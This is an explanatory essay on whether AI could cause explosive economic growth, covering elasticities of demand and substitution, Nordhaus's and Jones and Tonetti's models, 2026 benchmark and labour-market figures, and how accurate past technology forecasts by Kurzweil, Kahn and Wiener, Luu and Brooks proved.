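The effect of cheaper computing also depends on how much more of it people buy, which is measured by the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of one, buyers buy proportionately more as prices fall, so total spending stays the same. The table shows what happens after a thousandfold fall in price if the elasticity stays constant.

| Price elasticity of demand | Quantity bought | Total spending |
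|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 250 times as much | Falls by three quarters |
| 1.0 | 1,000 times as much | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | 4,000 times as much | Rises fourfold |

Spending matters because an industry's contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its rate of improvement. An industry with a 4 percent share that improves by 30 percent a year adds about 1.2 percentage points to growth. If its share shrinks to 1 percent, it adds only 0.3 points, even if it still improves by 30 percent a year.

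In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), argued that Kurzweil's forecast depends on the elasticity of demand for computing. If the elasticity is below one, computers will go on doing mostly what they already do, at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth will fade to zero. If it is above one, digital technology will take over one industry after another, and each will start improving at computing's pace. This had already happened in communications, where yearly progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent to about 70 percent around 1990.

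Growth stays near its usual 3 percent only if the elasticity is very close to one, which is why Quiggin called the situation a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one. He suggested it might stay close to one because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement requires exponentially more computing. The scaling laws for language models have since shown a similar pattern.

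Later figures point to an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Businesses bought vastly more computing but spent a smaller share of their income on it. These figures predate much of the spending on AI data centers, which could push the share back up.

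The share of spending shifts from fast-improving industries to slow-improving ones. William Baumol and William Bowen explained the mechanism in the 1960s using the performing arts. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or the musicians will leave for other jobs. Economists call the resulting rise in prices Baumol's cost disease.

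Suppose a worker can make one phone a day or teach one class a day. If phone-making becomes ten times as productive and everyone's wages rise tenfold, a phone still costs the same, but a class costs ten times as much. A family that keeps buying one phone for every class used to spend half of that money on phones and now spends an eleventh, so further progress in phone-making can hardly make the family richer.

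Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for this pattern in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share slightly, as Baumol expected, which lowered total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products, however, gained share as their prices fell. Even if consumers came to spend nearly everything on such products, total growth would only approach that industry's growth rate, not accelerate without limit.

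### Nordhaus's tests for runaway growth

Runaway growth has to come from production. In Nordhaus's model, firms combine labor with "information capital" such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative costs change. If it is below one, labor becomes the bottleneck and progress in computing eventually stops adding to growth. If it is above one, information capital comes to dominate production, including the production of more information capital, so growth keeps accelerating. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves 10 percent a year, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

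Nordhaus derived tests from the model and applied them to US data up to 2014 or 2015. He counted growth of 20 percent a year as the Singularity.

| Sign of approaching runaway growth | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Ambiguous, close to one | – |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No | – |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes | About 2100 |
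| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Yes | More than a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No | – |

Newer evidence changes some of these results. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, so the first test now looks negative. The third test is still positive, because capital's share of business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. At that pace the share would reach 80 percent around 2120. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent when the share reaches that level. On the fifth test, the falling share of income paid to computers counts against runaway growth, although Nordhaus found the strongest increase in software and other intellectual property.

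Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that runaway growth had not begun, but his dates are not very reliable because he extended slow trends at a constant pace, whereas his own model predicts that growth accelerates. Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures based on past automation. In one, growth eventually explodes, and in another it falls below today's rate. These two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so economic statistics may give little warning of explosive growth.

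### Electric motors, computers and the pace of institutions

A technology that could change most factory work may take decades to do so. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

The first factories to switch to electricity replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, which let firms build single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Firms had to wait for old buildings to wear out and for engineers and managers to learn how to design new ones, so manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

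Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in US output per hour later rose from about 1.5 percent a year to an average of nearly 3 percent from 1995 to 2005, then fell back to about 1.5 percent.

Coyle and Hampton investigated whether slower progress in computing had caused this second slowdown, but the timing does not fit. Productivity growth weakened in the mid-2000s, while the price of computing, with GPUs and cloud computing included, kept falling at its usual pace until about 2015. They conclude that firms lack the other investments and the new ways of organizing work that would let them use computing power well.

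The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread in the same way. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to try them, and changing firms and laws to make full use of them. Researchers can invent methods very quickly, but institutions change slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to take decades.

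A hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. In a 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, so counting users would greatly overstate how much work had changed.

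AI could spread faster than electricity did because people can use it on computers they already own, while factories had to install wiring and motors. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release. An AI that could do an entire job might also require less reorganization than a tool does, since it could fit into a firm much as a new employee does. New companies could also start with AI and take customers from older ones that adapt slowly.

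Laws can slow adoption, but competition makes such limits hard to keep. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of certain machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that smugglers kept taking machines, blueprints and workers abroad until Parliament gave up the bans. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent very fast growth from AI but do not rule it out. The example also supports the opposing view, since other countries still needed decades to industrialize.

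### If AI can replace workers

Kurzweil said little about how fast the economy would grow. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes his 2001 remark that the economy "wants" to grow faster than the 3.5 percent a year that policymakers treated as its speed limit. Economists have since made a much more careful case for rapid growth:

1. *Workers are scarce today.* An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, and extra machines add less and less when nobody is free to run them.
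2. *AI workers would remove that limit.* If AI can do any job, the economy can also spend its output on more labor. Doubling both labor and machines roughly doubles output, which pays for the next doubling.
3. *Some AI workers would do research.* Their ideas make all the other workers and machines more productive. Output then more than doubles when inputs double, and the growth rate itself rises.

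The third step has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is everything the economy can build, including AI workers. Growth accelerates if r + β exceeds one, where r measures how strongly research effort raises A in the long run. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that r is about 0.32 for the US economy, so β only has to exceed 0.68. If doubling K doubles output at a given level of technology, β is one, well above that threshold.

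History offers some support. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth gradually sped up. This feedback loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers would restore it, because their number would depend on investment instead of births.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what happens if technology stands still. At 2023 chip prices, enough computing to match a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second cost about $15,000 per AI worker. If such a worker were as productive as an average American, their model gives economic growth above 30 percent a year once the economy invests about 20 percent of its income, as many countries already do. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000 per worker and growth that fast looks unlikely. But if price-performance keeps growing by 49 percent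 a year, the cost would fall tenfold in less than six years.

The calculation leaves out robots and the rise in chip prices that such enormous demand would cause. It also assumes that AI software can use computing as efficiently as a brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Other models differ on how much AI has to automate to greatly raise growth. In a review, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating only research might not. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a singularity within six years in a simple simulation that fully automates software research but only 5 percent of work in other sectors. In their model, better software helps other fields of research,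 and the extra output funds more research everywhere. If AI only speeds up AI research, as it may already be doing, growth depends on how strong these effects are in practice.

### How easily tasks substitute for one another

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to "weak links", the tasks that hold back production when everything else improves. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If σ is close to zero, tasks must be combined in nearly fixed proportions, so free engines do not help a carmaker that has run out of tires. If σ is higher, a firm can make up for scarce tasks by using more of the cheap ones.

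Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain from making a share s of the economy's work infinitely productive:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is one and the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), the limit of the bottleneck formula. Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so with that σ, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, automating all the thinking work people do on computers, which they put at a third of the economy, raises output by about 19 percent.

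Erdil and Besiroglu get far larger gains from a similar formula. When σ is one half and AI automates 90 percent of tasks, output grows 100-fold in their calculation, compared with 10-fold in Jones and Tonetti's. The results differ because Jones and Tonetti hold the remaining tasks constant, while Erdil and Besiroglu move all the freed workers and machines into them. Those tasks then have ten times as many people and machines, which raises output another tenfold.

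| Share of work automated | σ | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 90 percent | 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 90 percent | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The true figure probably lies between the last two columns, since an accountant can become an electrician but needs time to retrain. Even with the σ that Jones and Tonetti prefer, a 27-fold gain would mean growth of nearly 12 percent a year if it took thirty years, but only about 3 percent if it took a century. A forecast therefore depends on the pace of automation and retraining as well as on σ.

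Past growth also came mainly from extending machines to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, they would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth. This estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call "heroic". Halving the resulting automation rate removes most of machines' estimated advantage over workers.

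Their growth forecasts depend heavily on the pace of progress. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the fast scenario in which growth is 13 percent in 2040. It predicts that automation will happen sooner, raising growth to at least 30 percent by then.

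The optimists' best argument is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, matters only while some tasks still need people. Past machines always left such tasks, so there is no historical evidence of what happens when none remain. The skeptics can answer that 95 percent automation is very different from 100 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do the last few percent, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

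### Benchmarks and useful work in 2026

Freelance projects offer a direct way to measure how much work AI can take over. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professionals'. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice what it reported for two other leading models.

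The bottleneck formula helps convert these scores into time saved. Suppose freelancers try AI on every project, check the result and redo the failures themselves. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the project, a 41.3 percent success rate lets them finish about 1.5 times as many projects. At 2.5 percent, they would have spent more time checking than the AI saved. AI can therefore improve for years with almost no economic effect and then become useful quite suddenly. The index leaves out much of a freelancer's job, such as finding clients and agreeing on what they want.

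OpenAI has published similar figures for its own researchers in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing the code that serves models to users. If a team had split its time equally between these two kinds of work, writing serving code would make up almost four-fifths of the work left for people.

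The median researcher used AI agents costing $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few employers outside AI laboratories would pay that much to assist one employee, though the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. But when Epoch AI tested models on its own work and had staff grade the results by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard expected of employees and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. None of the six models tested fully met that standard on any task. They relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch AI is one small organization with high standards, so other employers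 might find the same output good enough.

### Productivity and employment figures

A forecaster can estimate AI's effect on national productivity by multiplying the share of work it changes by the average cost saving. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that firms would profitably automate 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4 percent. This gives a total productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 percentage points a year.

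Acemoglu based his estimate of the cost savings per task on experiments with early language models, and AI can now do much more. If AI changed 20 percent of tasks and saved twice as much on each, multiplying the two as he did would give almost 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. That would be a large effect compared with earlier technologies, but far from explosive growth.

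US output per hour grew by about 2 percent a year from the end of 2019 to late 2025, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous twelve years. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the pandemic also caused large swings during this period. Investment in AI has had a clearer effect than its use. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4 percent of US GDP, accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Much of the equipment was imported, so the net contribution was smaller.

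The strongest sign of an effect on jobs comes from young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records to study people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Their employment had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain part of the fall, although the estimate adjusts for changes that affected whole firms.

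Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found that chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time but had not measurably changed their pay or hours by 2024. The US unemployment rate was 4.4 percent at the end of 2025, about a point above its 2023 low but still modest by historical standards. All these figures predate the jump in the Remote Labor Index to 41.3 percent, so they reflect the slow adoption of weaker models more than the effect of current ones.

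### Benefits and harms outside GDP

GDP is also an incomplete measure of AI's effects on society. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than faster growth. If AI-based research gave the average person another decade of healthy life, most of the value of those years would not appear in GDP.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may speed up its risks, so harm could arrive sooner than growth. An economy has to automate nearly all its bottlenecks before growth takes off, but an attacker needs to break only one link. If a financial system has ten essential parts and each has a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 percent. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at everything else to bring down a bank, even though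 that AI would add little to GDP.

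## How earlier forecasts of this kind turned out

Forecasters have extrapolated technology trends to specific dates since at least the 1960s, and many of those dates have passed, so the results give a rough idea of how often such forecasts come true. Published accuracy scores need careful reading, though, because those for Ray Kurzweil's predictions alone range from 7 to 94 percent.

### Grading a forecast

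A grader should settle the exact wording of a forecast before checking what happened. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer graded the two claims separately, marking the first false and the second true. The obvious second claim therefore raised the score to 50 percent even though the bold first claim had failed.

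The date matters just as much. Kurzweil also expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. Neither was true that year, but the pandemic arguably made both true a few months later. Stuart Armstrong, then an Oxford researcher, organized the grading for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* and asked volunteers to ignore the pandemic's effects. He also told them to mark a forecast of a pandemic "in 2018" as false or weakly false, but "around 2018" as true or weakly true.

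Forecasters tend to judge themselves generously. Kurzweil has counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent AI skeptic, counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Both scores come to 94 percent. Hines, a futurist who collects such figures, puts his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67 percent.

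Some claims should count as neither hits nor misses. The physicist Michio Kaku wrote that various things "may" happen, which is true whether or not they do. The programmer Dan Luu therefore left these claims out when he graded futurists in 2022. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson predicted that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody can grade this prediction until such an AI exists.

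Well-known correct predictions are weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy unless the wrong ones are counted too. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. But as Luu points out, someone who is right only 4 percent of the time can list 20 correct predictions after making 500.

A long list of predictions also provides less evidence than its length suggests, because predictions that share an assumption tend to fail together. If the outcomes of every pair in a list of 172 have a correlation of 0.1, the list is worth only about 172/(1 + 171 × 0.1), or 9.5, independent predictions. A score of 42 percent then has a standard error of about 16 percentage points as an estimate of the forecaster's general accuracy, instead of the 4 points it would have if all 172 were independent.

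### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for outsiders to grade its predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded much more harshly. In 2020 another 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019, making 3,078 judgments in total.

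| Grader | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 | 86% | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | For 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – |

Partial credit explains much of the difference. Kurzweil's 86 percent includes 12 predictions that he considers essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two. Luu gives credit only if a prediction came true as written. By that standard, the 34 volunteers' score for 2019 drops to about 12 percent, not far from Luu's 7 percent for a different list.

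The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, Kurzweil might count one miss where Armstrong counts four. People also disagree about what words mean and what the facts are. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to count a processor with several cores as several computers. Another suggested that some volunteers might not know how far the latest technology had spread.

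Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment" and thought even 30 percent was much better than chance, since many of the predictions were specific. But nobody had asked other people in 1999 to judge the same statements, so there is no baseline for comparing Kurzweil with an informed contemporary. A simple count also gives a trivial prediction as much weight as Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, which looks much more plausible now than it did to most people in 1999.

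His defenders suggest that he gets the events right but the dates too early, and that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. Grading his predictions for 2019 again in later years would test this. Most should be true by 2029 if he is always ten years early, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Scores will probably rise in any case, because many of the predictions, once true, stay true.

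Armstrong's totals do not separate the predictions by type, though *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists each prediction's average grade. These examples from the 2019 list illustrate the differences but are too few to give a success rate for each type.

| Type | Prediction for 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Lattices of carbon nanotubes are a common form of computer circuitry | False, since chips still use silicon |
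| Software | Translation programs help people converse | Largely true, but only just in time |
| Products | Phone calls routinely include 3D images projected through glasses | False, according to every grader |
| Social effects | An underclass still exists, and privacy remains a major issue | The two best-scoring predictions |

The hardware prediction failed because Kurzweil named the technology that would replace silicon. He could have forecast a fall in the price of computing without knowing which material chipmakers would use. Among his predictions about products, those about virtual reality were the least accurate. All five predictions that every volunteer marked false concerned virtual reality, realistic projections of distant people or simulated touch.

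The two successful social predictions were both that an existing problem would continue. Kurzweil did much worse when he predicted large social changes, such as a life expectancy above 100.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurd failure). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

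About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with no more than 50 percent in any of the other eight fields. The experts gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defense.

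Albright asked whether Moore's law had made computing easier to forecast. That is plausible, because steadily falling costs gradually make many different products affordable, and a forecaster does not have to guess which invention will come first. But Kahn and Wiener, who correctly predicted many uses of computers, missed how small and cheap the machines would become, as the British economist Kay notes. They expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer.

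Each field has only 11 forecasts on average, so changing two or three verdicts would move a typical field's score by about 20 points. The experts also disagreed about vague forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, adds that nobody knows how obvious each forecast seemed in 1967.

Muehlhauser mainly criticizes Kahn and Wiener for overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, which he takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true. The Brier score, which measures the penalty for such confidence, is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

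If they gave every forecast a 92.5 percent chance, their Brier score works out as follows:

1. The 45 percent that came true contribute 0.45 × 0.075², or 0.003.
2. The 55 percent that failed contribute 0.55 × 0.925², or 0.47.
3. The total is about 0.47. Giving every forecast a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25.

In computing and communications, the same confidence scores about 0.18, which is better than 0.25. The forecasters' confidence was therefore fairly reasonable in the field that became famous for exponential growth, but they were wrong to be just as confident about everything else.

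### Luu's comparison of methods

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Only three had made enough clear predictions for a meaningful accuracy score. Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent, Kurzweil 7 and Kaku 3. According to Luu, such forecasters apply one or two big ideas, often exponential growth, to subjects they know only superficially, and rarely study their own mistakes.

Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, but wrongly concluded from this that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread, which should have warned him that people would have less use for extra lines.

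Luu also looked at forecasters with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 for predictions about his own industry. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. This method is reliable but gives little warning of a big change, because Caplan would bet on one only when it was already very likely.

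Luu's comparison is weaker evidence about methods than it appears from the scores. He graded the predictions himself and read only about half of Kaku's book. He also chose the successful forecasters from memory, a source of bias he acknowledges. Yegge made only nine predictions, mostly for the next five to ten years, whereas Kaku was writing about 2020 and beyond. Expertise probably helps, but easier questions would also produce a higher score.

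### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, to counter what he saw as hype. He has graded them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that they held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall.

Brooks's latest tables, from mid-2026, contain 53 dates for self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* leaves 19 of them open and treats the other 34 as settled. Of those 34, 25 are for predictions that something will not happen before a certain year, or within his lifetime. Most of these 25 have held, including his prediction that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of US car sales before 2027. But someone who expected nothing to change would also have got those right.

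The other nine are a harder test because Brooks had to say when something would happen. By his own judgment, six came true, including the launch of people into orbit on an American rocket by 2021. Three of the six predicted that academics and journalists would discuss the limits of deep learning. Another predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks counts large language models as that next big thing, but they are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader would reject this prediction and give him five out of nine.

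Brooks's clearest mistake was being too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pickup and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo already offers roughly that in several cities. Brooks still wants to claim he was accurate about self-driving taxis because Waymo's staff can advise the cars remotely and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Waymo does use that help, but Brooks is judging his own prediction generously, as Kurzweil does with his.

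Brooks also settled seven predictions before their dates. Two of these were that robots that help elderly people with tasks such as getting out of bed, and robots that carry packages from a van into a house, would not be in use before 2028. Both will probably prove correct, since Brooks knows of no convincing demonstration of either robot, but a grader should wait until 2028.

Some of his recent claims are hard to grade because they have no date and don't specify how many jobs would have to disappear to prove them wrong. For example, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as writing that "we are not on the verge of" eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI. This is as hard to grade as Kaku's claims about what "may" happen.

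### Brooks's objection to exponentialism

Brooks uses "exponentialism" to mean the mistake of assuming that some other process will "follow a Moore's-like law when it is unwarranted to so argue." His example in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) is the iPod. The storage available for $400 or less rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, a trend Brooks used to show sponsors. If it had kept doubling every year, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256.

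The growth stopped because 160 gigabytes was enough for almost anyone's music. Storage kept getting cheaper, and in 2017 several thousand gigabytes of ordinary disk storage cost less than $400. The example is therefore good evidence against extrapolating what companies will put in a product, but weak evidence against extrapolating the cost of its parts.

Brooks applied the same warning to AI, with less success. He wrote in 2017 that deep learning's breakthrough was "an isolated event" and that no law governed how often another would come. But AI's time horizon on METR's tasks has grown exponentially since 2019. Nobody had shown in 2017 that AI would improve at a regular pace, as he said, but he was wrong to infer that it would not.

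### Forecasters who underestimated AI

Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from a group of them. The best AI system at the time solved about 7 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 13 percent by mid-2022 and a little over 50 percent by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50 percent in June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected.

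The forecasters also underestimated performance on a broad test of knowledge, expecting 57 percent when the best system scored 68. They slightly overestimated performance at recognizing images deliberately altered to fool the system, expecting 70 percent when the result was 67. Four questions, one of them about video, are too few to establish a general bias, but they show that the same forecasters, using the same method, can underestimate progress on one ability and overestimate it on another.

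In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because growth might have sped up. She put a 60 percent chance on a result between 15 and 40 hours.

Within two months she considered this much too low. METR had estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

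METR's November estimate was about 40 hours, at the top of her original range. If it is unchanged at the end of December, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, or less than three months of progress at the recent rate. Her revised guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5, or almost five months. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but it suggests that forecasters can overcorrect after a surprise.

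Many forecasters have recently brought forward their dates for more powerful AI. For example, the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). A revision shows that forecasters no longer believe their old date, but it is too early to tell whether either date is right.

### Inputs, capabilities and social effects

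The record partly supports the view that forecasters are most accurate about inputs such as the price of computing, less accurate about capabilities, where they err in both directions, and least accurate about social effects.

Among forecasts of inputs, Moravec's dates for brain-scale hardware and Cotra's assumptions about chip prices and spending were close, and a simple cost trend predicted solar power better than the energy models did. The chip industry's clock-speed forecasts and Kurzweil's projection of how much computing $1,000 would buy in 2023 were badly wrong. The successful forecasts tracked costs or spending and assumed growth near the measured long-run rate, whereas Kurzweil assumed that growth would keep speeding up.

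Whether forecasts of capabilities were too early or too late seems to depend on the kind of work. They were too early for driverless cars and household robots, and too late for competition mathematics and long programming tasks. One likely reason is that computers can check proofs and programs easily, while robots have to practice in the physical world. That explanation came after the results, however, so it still needs to be tested on new forecasts.

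Forecasts of social effects have the thinnest track record, because few include both a number and a date. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. It estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. ChatGPT's rapid spread doesn't fit the 20-year figure well, though using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganizing a firm around it.

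For a new forecast known only to be bold, specific and at least ten years ahead, a reasonable starting probability is 25 to 45 percent. The volunteer groups' scores for Kurzweil, which include credit for predictions that were only weakly true, and the overall score for Kahn and Wiener fall roughly in this range. The starting probability should be much lower if only predictions that come true as written count, as in Luu's grading. It can be higher if the forecast extends a measured cost over a few years, and should be lower if the forecast also names the winning product, the year people will adopt it and how their lives will change.
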